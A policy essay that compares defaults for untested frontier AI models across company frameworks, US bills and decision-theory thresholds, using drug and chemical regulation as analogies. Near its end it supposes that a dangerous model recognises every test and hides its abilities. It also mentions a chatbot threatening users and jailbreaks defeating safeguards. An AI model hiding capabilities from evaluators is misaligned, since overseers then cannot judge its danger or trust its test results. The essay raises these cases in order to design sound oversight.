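The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a High model. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, but it must first announce the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. A food regulator would not raise the limit on one contaminant because a worse one was already on sale, but the reasoning is more defensible for deliberate misuse, since an attacker who can use the unprotected system gains little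 from a second one. The exception still lets the least careful developer weaken the default for everybody else.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds take effect earlier. The company sets each one below the level of capability it considers dangerous, so a model that reaches it may still be safe, but a later version might not be. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and released the model with extra protections against such misuse.

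The FDA expects more studies as exposure to a packaging compound rises, and an alert is closer to that practice than to a fixed limit. An alert depends on somebody having run the test, so it does nothing about a model that nobody has tested. Google DeepMind's April 2026 policy lets the company move a threshold that a model has already reached. This amounts to a way of leaving the default, but the company sets the standard of proof and judges the evidence itself.

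### Whether evidence has ever loosened a default

Test results have kept some models out of the strict class. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 at Level 2 in October 2025 on the basis of its tests, as it had done with Sonnet 4. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models more extensively before publishing their weights in August 2025, because it could never recall them. It trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. These copies still fell short of High, and OpenAI released the models.

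However, there seems to be no public case of a developer putting a model under strict safeguards as a precaution, testing it further and then lifting the safeguards. Developers replace their models within months, whereas chemicals stay the same while toxicologists study them. Opus 4.1 came out eleven weeks after Opus 4. If Anthropic had cleared Opus 4 after a year of testing, many customers would already have moved to its successors, which were more capable and might have needed Level 3 anyway.

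Developers have loosened their requirements without any such evidence. About a week before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic changed the Level 3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been realistic about what the company could defend against, but Anthropic made it when it would soon have to meet the standard, without having learned anything new about how dangerous the model was.

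The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if it couldn't build them in time. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The current version of the policy, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies heavily on regular risk reports.

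Anthropic makes a serious argument that a company following a strict default alone loses business to competitors whose models remain just as dangerous. But the commitment to pause mattered most when the evidence was weak and the safeguards weren't ready, which is also when competition makes a company lose the most by pausing. The classifiers stayed in place because they were cheap. A default that would make a company lose its lead probably has to apply to its competitors too, and the surest way to ensure that is by law.

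### Approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The strictest default for an unevaluated model is in the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so a model that nobody had evaluated would stay off the market. The developer would have to satisfy the regulator using assessments by independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' work. The United States already regulates food additives and new chemicals this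 way.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The burden of proof would therefore fall mainly on the developer, although the government would run the tests. A developer without test results could not show that its model met the standards.

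Testing before internal use differs in an important way from MONITOR's approval before release. A rule that applies only at release would not cover models such as Anthropic's three unreleased models, even though the company may be using them to build their successors.

The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could use this power to forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in that time (sixfold a year for 1.5 years). The Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency, however, would begin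 almost immediately.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It grew out of a draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two had a full bill in July, which Trahan has since revised without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it contains no binding federal safety standards.

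The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to write and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess whether each of their frontier models could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including its risk assessments, by the time they release the model.

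A developer that skips the assessment breaks the law, but the model doesn't automatically come off the market. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, which averages about $4.6 million a day. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation would take about a fifth of its daily revenue. A company with ten times the revenue could accept the fine as an ordinary business expense.

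To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would need to find that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would then go through these stages:

1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. With a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days.
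3. To renew the final order, the Secretary needs a fresh finding.

If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. Unlike a toxicological default, which has no expiry date, the restrictions last at most 135 days in total unless they are renewed. They can therefore end even if nobody has learned anything reassuring about the model.

The government would also find it hardest to act against the models it knew least about, as EPA did with chemicals under the 1976 law. The July bill does require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation with access to their records at any time. The organisation must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. EPA had nothing comparable. But an emergency order can't retrieve weights that a developer has already published, so a power to act after release comes too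 late for open models.

Supporters can fairly answer that shutting down a product without evidence of danger is a drastic step, and that a deadline stops officials from leaving a restriction in place through inertia. Unlike EPA's old guidelines, the July bill also requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it, and requires the Secretary to lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. Each developer would at least know what evidence to produce.

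The standard for passing an assessment is more lenient than it may sound, because "acceptable" mitigation means only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make a similar allowance for impurities in medicines. For AI, the people who benefit and the people at risk may be different, and estimates of both the benefits and the risk are guesses.

The bill would discourage verification organisations from being lenient. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. REACH has no equivalent penalty for a consultant who prepares a poor dossier.

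The July text has a serious weakness. It uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and so would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it, although the bill directs the official to consider improvements in efficiency.

### Other proposals to test before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had earlier proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on congress.wiki also calls for a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. This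 comes closer than the other bills to what Munro and colleagues did with animal studies, because the government would collect the data first and then base the long-term requirements on them.

Another Senate proposal, by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was still under negotiation in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. As Reuters described it, the government would have to act to stop a model, so an untested one could be sold by default. The senators had not decided who would run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws.

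In September, opponents blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Access for a fixed period protects people only if the release has to wait for the test results. The 1976 chemicals law had no such requirement, so a company could start making a new chemical when the EPA's 90-day review period ended, unless the agency had acted.

Any requirement to test before release also depends on how many tests the evaluators can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a blueprint for federal oversight, warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose the evaluators can assess 16 models a year and developers submit 24. After a year, eight models are waiting, and the last will not be fully assessed for another six months. Under MONITOR, the developer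 would have to wait to release the model, as makers of new chemicals do when EPA is late, whereas under a bill like FRONTIER the model would be in use in the meantime.

The institute also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five leading developers. It thinks government testing might be faster and more independent. SAFE takes that approach, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations. Government testers would have less reason to please the companies but would depend on Congress for staff and money.

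### Voluntary testing and OpenAI's staged limits

The executive branch has gone further than existing law. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach, and report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A voluntary accord, such as the one reached in September 2026, can't bind a company that declines to join. It may still produce useful evidence, as the EPA's voluntary testing programme did, because AI developers also have reason to expect stricter rules from Congress if they refuse.

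On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limits in stages, showing each time that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control.

This default would cover a whole level of capability, whereas the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent each covered one model. Because it would apply to every developer that joined, it also addresses the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its commitments to pause. The developers would still have to agree on how to measure the level (OpenAI favours perplexity) and who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If each company decides for itself, the arrangement has the same weakness as existing company policies. Under the SAFE draft's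 limits on the growth of capabilities, the government would decide.

Evidence about safeguards also differs from the evidence that usually lifts a toxicological default, which shows that a chemical is less harmful than the default assumes. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would assume that the danger is real and show that they can contain it, much as a manufacturer might show that nothing leaks out of a package. Safeguards can fail suddenly when somebody finds a new jailbreak, so a developer would have to keep supplying this evidence after it had passed the limit.

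The table compares these measures with Europe's default for untested nitrosamines in medicines. The entry for the FRONTIER Act follows the July text.

| Measure | What brings a substance or model under it | What applies until evidence arrives | Who has to supply the evidence | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European nitrosamine default | Membership of a dangerous chemical family | A very low daily limit | The drug company | A higher category based on structure, or specified tests that find no mutations |
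| Anthropic's Level 3 (2025) | Tests that can't show the model is far enough below the threshold | Release with classifiers and tighter security | Anthropic | Anthropic's own conclusion that the model is below the threshold |
| OpenAI's precautionary "High" (2025) | A plausible but unproven dangerous capability | Release with monitors and refusals | OpenAI | OpenAI's own reclassification, or lower requirements after a competitor's unprotected release |
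| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | A test result approaching the dangerous level | More tests and earlier work on safeguards | Google DeepMind | The company's judgement that the model is still far from the dangerous level |
| MONITOR Act | Status as an advanced model | No release | The developer, through independent assessors | The regulator's approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Status as a frontier model | Government testing before release or internal use | The developer, with the government running the tests | Meeting the government's safety standards |
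| FRONTIER Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Release, with fines for a developer that skips its assessment | The government, if it wants to stop the model | The conditions stated in the order, the end of the risk, or expiry after 45 or 90 days |
| OpenAI's staged limits | AI reaching an agreed level of capability | No step beyond that level | The developers | Showing adequate safeguards |

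## How strict a default for AI models should be

For unevaluated models, companies and legislators have chosen defaults that range from release with extra filters to no release at all. A regulator choosing among them has to weigh the risk of releasing a dangerous model against the risk of holding back a harmless one.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm avoided by restricting a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by restricting a harmless one. On average, a restriction avoids p × H and costs (1 − p) × B, so it is worthwhile when:

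p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 9 times B, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If H is 99 times B, the threshold falls to 1%. Two regulators who agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous can therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about the size of the harm.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to cover testing, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how it works for tuberculosis. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda put their threshold for treatment at 52.5%, while a calculation from published data gave 2.7%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harming a patient with needless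 treatment than about letting the disease harm them. Officials could have a similar bias in either direction, depending on which mistake would get them blamed. Writing down H and B at least lets other people see the bias.

### Testing first

The choice changes if the regulator can get a test done before deciding. Let Se be the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches, and Sp its specificity, the share of harmless models it clears. By the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give, a free test is worth running only when p lies between these two values:

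lower limit = (1 − Sp) × B ÷ [(1 − Sp) × B + Se × H]

upper limit = Sp × B ÷ [Sp × B + (1 − Se) × H]

Below the lower limit, the regulator would allow the model even if it failed the test. Above the upper limit, the regulator would restrict it even if it passed. The table compares two tests that each clear 90% of harmless models:

| Size of H | Threshold without a test | Range in which a test that misses 20% of dangerous models helps | Range in which a test that misses 2% helps |
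|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × B | 10% | 1.4% to 33% | 1.1% to 83% |
| 99 × B | 1% | 0.13% to 4.3% | 0.10% to 31% |

Suppose H is 99 times B and a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A regulator should allow its release if it passes the more sensitive test, but not if it passes only the weaker one. The larger the possible harm, the more a regulator should insist on thorough elicitation before accepting a reassuring result.

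Tests also take money and time. With H at 9 times B and p at 5%, releasing the model untested does harm worth 0.45B on average. Running the weaker test and following its result reduces the average loss to about 0.19B, so the test is worth running if its price plus the losses from any delay total less than about 0.26B.

### One model in four states

Real restrictions come in degrees. In the following illustration, which is not a proposal for actual limits, H is 99 times B and all the other figures are invented:

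| Restriction | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and yearly retests only | 0% | 0% | Below 0.07% |
| Public access with filters and monitoring | 5% | 70% | 0.07% to 1.4% |
| Access for vetted customers only | 40% | 95% | 1.4% to 11% |
| No outside release | 100% | 100% | Above 11% |

The limits in the last column come from applying the decision rule to each step up in strictness. For example, moving from filters to vetted customers loses another 35% of the benefit and avoids another 25% of the harm, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.25 × 99), or 1.4%.

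Now take a new leading model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. From experience with similar models, the regulator puts the chance at 20%. The model then passes three rounds of testing. Each round misses 10% of dangerous models, while the share of harmless models that pass rises from 70% to 80% and then 90%. After each pass:

new odds = old odds × (share of dangerous models that pass ÷ share of harmless models that pass)

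A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Passing the cheap screening lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.036, a probability of 3.4%.

| State of the evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Default restriction | Evidence that lifts it | Event that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 20% | No outside release, and limits on use inside the company | A pass in cheap screening, such as biology exams and a comparison with tested models | A major new round of training that makes the old results irrelevant |
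| Cheap screening | 3.4% | Vetted customers only | A pass in capability tests with good tools, many attempts and refusals removed | Evidence that the model hid its ability in the capability tests, or a new technique that greatly raises its scores |
| Well-elicited capability tests | 0.4% | Public access with filters and monitoring | A trial in which novices do no better with the model's help, then six months of monitored release without a serious incident | A serious incident, or a yearly retest that shows a clear gain |
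| Human studies and monitored release | 0.05% | Incident reports and yearly retests | Withdrawal of the model from use | Return of the model to service |

A model that fails the basic screening can still take the well-elicited tests, much as a chemical above its threshold of toxicological concern can still go through an ordinary assessment. Failing the screening raises the model's probability to 43%, but passing the well-elicited tests would lower it to 8.6%, which is low enough for vetted customers.

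A weaker model would start with lighter requirements. If the regulator estimated a 0.3% chance that the model was dangerous, the developer could release it immediately with filters, and could remove the filters after the model passed one cheap screening test.

The calculation assumes that errors in the three rounds of testing are independent. If one dangerous model in twenty instead recognises every test, including the human trial, and hides its ability, the probability that a model is dangerous after three passes is 2.5% rather than 0.05%, and it should still be available only to vetted customers. More tests of the same sort wouldn't help much. The regulator would need a different kind of evidence, such as results from a method that can detect hidden abilities.

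Economists have a formal argument for relaxing limits in stages. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by waiting. The developer may know more than the regulator, but it doesn't bear all the harm. The best guaranteed result comes from a hard cap, set at each point to the level the regulator would choose on its own information. The developer can stay below the cap if it privately learns something worrying, but it can't exceed the cap if it is too optimistic. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) finds that without such a limit, there is no bound on how bad the outcome can be for society.

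The guarantee is only that society does no worse than if the regulator had made every decision itself, so it is weak if the regulator is badly informed. The model also treats expansion as irreversible, so it supports raising a cap in stages but doesn't cover the events that restore a restriction.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

A regulator that waits for strong evidence before making any rules may never get it, because much of it comes from companies, which have reasons not to produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They also quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in emails, because the emails might end up in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by asking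 for more research.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules include requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once. The decision rule also supports adopting process rules. Suppose again that H is 99 times B. If testing and registration reduce a model's benefit by 0.1%, and the early warning prevents 1% of the harm, they are worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.1%.

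This is a good argument for requiring the tests in the four-state scheme. It is a weaker argument for the scheme's ban on releasing an untested leading model, because the ban is a substantive rule that would need its own cost-benefit analysis.

Process rules also have drawbacks. The European chemicals law REACH led to thousands of incomplete dossiers, and an AI law could do the same. Casper and colleagues would counter this by making redacted documents public and letting courts compare a developer's practices with those of its peers. They answer complaints about the burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding items on their list. This is a fair reply for large companies, but it doesn't address the burden on small ones.

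Others want developers to show that a model is safe. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favour this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, along with safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They would err on the side of safety when data are limited.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, recounts a disaster that changed American drug law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

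In that case a simple toxicity test would have been enough. A developer can show that its model failed to help with certain dangerous tasks, but can't show that it is harmless in every possible use. A workable law would therefore have to list which tests are sufficient, as European drug regulators do for nitrosamines. Somebody other than the developer should also judge the results. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under present company policies the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

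### Guesses, lost benefits and unknown harms

The decision rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. They add that forecasters can't earn trust through a track record either, because it would take on the order of 100 million predictions to expose a forecaster who never gives any event less than a 1% chance.

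Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. If restrictions were worthwhile only when the risk was above 1%, the two groups would support opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on numbers it can't justify to them. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

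A reader replies in a comment below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a government that allows a model is acting as if p were below the threshold. This doesn't fully answer the point about freedom, since many people think whoever wants to restrict others should bear the burden of proof. But the people who might die in an epidemic also have a claim, and they didn't agree to the risk.

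The p in the four-state scheme, the chance that a particular model has a particular ability, is also easier to estimate than the chance of extinction, because regulators can check it against earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasts of AI capabilities useful. Their objection applies more strongly to H, which depends on how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do.

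The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle for drawing attention to the losses from a new technology and away from its benefits. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful*, a summary from the University of Texas, gives one cause as loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than we enjoy equal gains. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) gives an example from AI policy, arguing that China's rules for generative AI set a standard no developer can meet, which pushes chatbots to refuse harmless requests.

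The decision rule meets Sunstein's objection only if B includes everything people lose because of the precaution. A model might speed up work on a vaccine or find security holes before criminals do. If counting such benefits makes B eleven times larger, H is 9 times B instead of 99 times, and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

Weighing the harm from delay against the burden of precautions can also favour caution. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the harm from delay in complex systems often grows exponentially, while the burden of acting early grows only linearly. If an outbreak doubles every week, waiting ten weeks makes it about a thousand times larger, whereas ten weeks of precautions are ten times as burdensome as one week. This argument is convincing for pathogens and self-spreading computer programs, but weaker for harms that grow slowly, such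 as fraud.

Some critics think that no estimate of this kind can work for AI. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that precautionary risk management doesn't suit models such as ChatGPT. It recommends regulating particular applications case by case and warns that precautionary rules may give the public a false sense of security. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) adds that regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable and would rely more on insurance and compensation for victims.

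Case-by-case rules and compensation for harm are sensible for many uses. A bank's lending software can do only limited harm, and a court can make the bank pay for it. But nobody will apply for permission to use a model for a biological attack, so case-by-case rules wouldn't prevent one. Compensation is also limited, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company with $20 billion in assets would expect to lose only $200 million, or 2% of the expected harm.

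Biological weapons and cyberattacks are also dangers that people have foreseen and can test for, at least in part. Howell's argument is stronger against the claim that such tests make a model safe in general.

### Where averages mislead

Averages are a reasonable guide when a regulator makes many decisions with moderate consequences, because the mistakes roughly balance out, but they work badly when a single harm could be irreversible.

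One difficulty is that if extinction counts as the loss of every future life, H is practically infinite and the threshold falls to zero. The regulator would then have to ban every model, even a spell checker with a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

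Small risks also add up across models. If a hundred models each have a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, as the model in the example does after its capability tests, there is a 33% chance that at least one is dangerous, assuming the chances are independent.

Regulators could address both problems by choosing a tolerable probability for the worst outcomes and dividing it among all the models in use, instead of calculating a threshold for each model from an enormous H. The FDA did something similar for packaging when it picked a cancer risk of one in a million. Choosing the tolerable probability is a value judgement, and politicians would have to defend it as one.

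A good record so far is weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence. Six months of monitored release has the same weakness, so the scheme also requires a human trial.

### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

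Barring the release of untested leading models by default is a form of approval regulation, in which a company must run experiments on a product and can't sell it until a regulator accepts the results. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a political scientist and historian of the FDA, sees several mismatches between AI and the approval system that works for drugs.

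A single AI product is hard to define. Every patient in a drug trial gets the same molecule, but developers can cheaply fine-tune an AI model into thousands of variants, and future models may create new models. Reviewers will have too many applications to examine any of them well if every variant needs approval, but dangerous variants will escape review if variants are exempt.

The harms of AI are also hard to list. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, can count the cases, and have decades of data on what happens to the patients. AI has no agreed list of harms, and the worst ones may never have happened before. Carpenter suggests that regulators write detailed scenarios, much as armies run war games, but warns against adopting the strictest rule just because someone can imagine AI ending the world.

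Finally, regulators may not know who is building models. Many small laboratories would be harder to watch than a few large companies, and developers could run experiments without reporting them. Even drug companies neglect studies once their product is on sale. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. A regulator that allows a monitored release therefore needs a restriction that returns automatically when the promised data don't arrive.

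*Certified Safe* makes the opposite case. Developers build leading models in similar stages, which gives a regulator natural points for review, and the cost of training keeps the number of models small. Its proposed process follows the certification of new aircraft:

1. The developer gets permission to train the model, after describing its plans and security.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer proposes a test for each.
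3. After training, the developer runs the tests and the regulator checks the results.
4. The regulator sets the conditions for release, and can recall the model later.

The claim that there will be few models to evaluate has become harder to defend. *Certified Safe* assumed that a threshold of 10^26 operations would filter out all but the most capable models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train. A lower threshold would catch them, along with many weaker models that don't need a full review. It would work better to set a low threshold and then use cheap screening to choose which models get a full review. The original model's results could cover its fine-tuned variants, unless a variant's own screening showed a significant gain in capability.

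Carpenter calls it "premature" to reject approval regulation. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and AI rules may be easier to reverse because fewer institutions depend on them yet. Carpenter suggests that governments could start with registration and incident reports, then use what they learn to decide whether to require approval. In the United States, such a system would probably survive a court challenge, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), partly because its procedures would protect developers with a grievance.

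### Small developers and open models

A fixed testing cost is hardest on small companies. A $2 million set of tests would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $1 billion a year, and 40% for one that brings in $5 million. Small developers can also lack the staff to deal with a regulator. *Certified Safe* mentions subsidies as one remedy. A lenient starting class for weaker models would help more, because most small developers would never need the expensive tests.

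Many small companies build on open-weight models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, reports that safety work costs these companies more. Models offered as a hosted service usually come with filters, whereas users of open models have to add their own. A law that put the whole burden on whoever deploys a model would hurt these companies most, even though the original developer can test the model once for everybody.

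A stricter default for publishing weights is still justified, because nobody can recall them. Suppose that testing takes a quarter of a model's useful life. If a company hosts the model and can withdraw it after a bad result, releasing it early risks a quarter of H, and waiting costs a quarter of B. The threshold stays at B ÷ (B + H). If the company publishes the weights early, it risks all of H, so waiting is worthwhile when:

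p > 0.25B ÷ (0.25B + H)

That lowers the threshold from 10% to 2.7% when H is 9 times B, and from 1% to 0.25% when H is 99 times B.

Defenders of open models can answer that H should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If an equally capable open model is already available, and attackers could do 90% of the harm with it, H falls from 99 times B to 9.9 times B. The threshold for a hosted model then rises from 1% to about 9%. This is a sound argument for a single model, but every release would make the next one easier to justify. A regulator could limit the problem by comparing new models only with open models that had passed the tests.

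### Testing fast enough

Regulators can review products faster without approving fewer of them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while the number of approvals rose. The shorter reviews came after drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of review.

For AI models, ten months is far too long. Take a model with a useful life of one year, a 5% chance of being dangerous, and H at 9 times B. If the weaker test from the earlier example takes up a share d of that year, and the model stays off the market in the meantime, the average loss is:

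0.185B × (1 − d) + 0.95B × d

Releasing the model untested loses 0.45B, so the test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about four months. If testing moved at the FDA's pace, the loss would be 0.82B, and the public would be better off without the test. This calculation assumes that harm builds up evenly over the year. A single catastrophe in the first month would justify a longer wait.

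A regulator could save time by agreeing on the tests while the model is still in training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. It would also need enough examiners. Carpenter notes that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer leading AI developers than American banks, but skilled testers can usually earn more at the companies they would examine.

Slow testing matters less to the public when the model is more likely to be dangerous. For the leading model in the four-state example, p is 20% and H is 99 times B, so the regulator would hold the model back whether or not a test was available. The developer would bear the cost of the delay and would have good reason to pay for more testers, as drug companies do.
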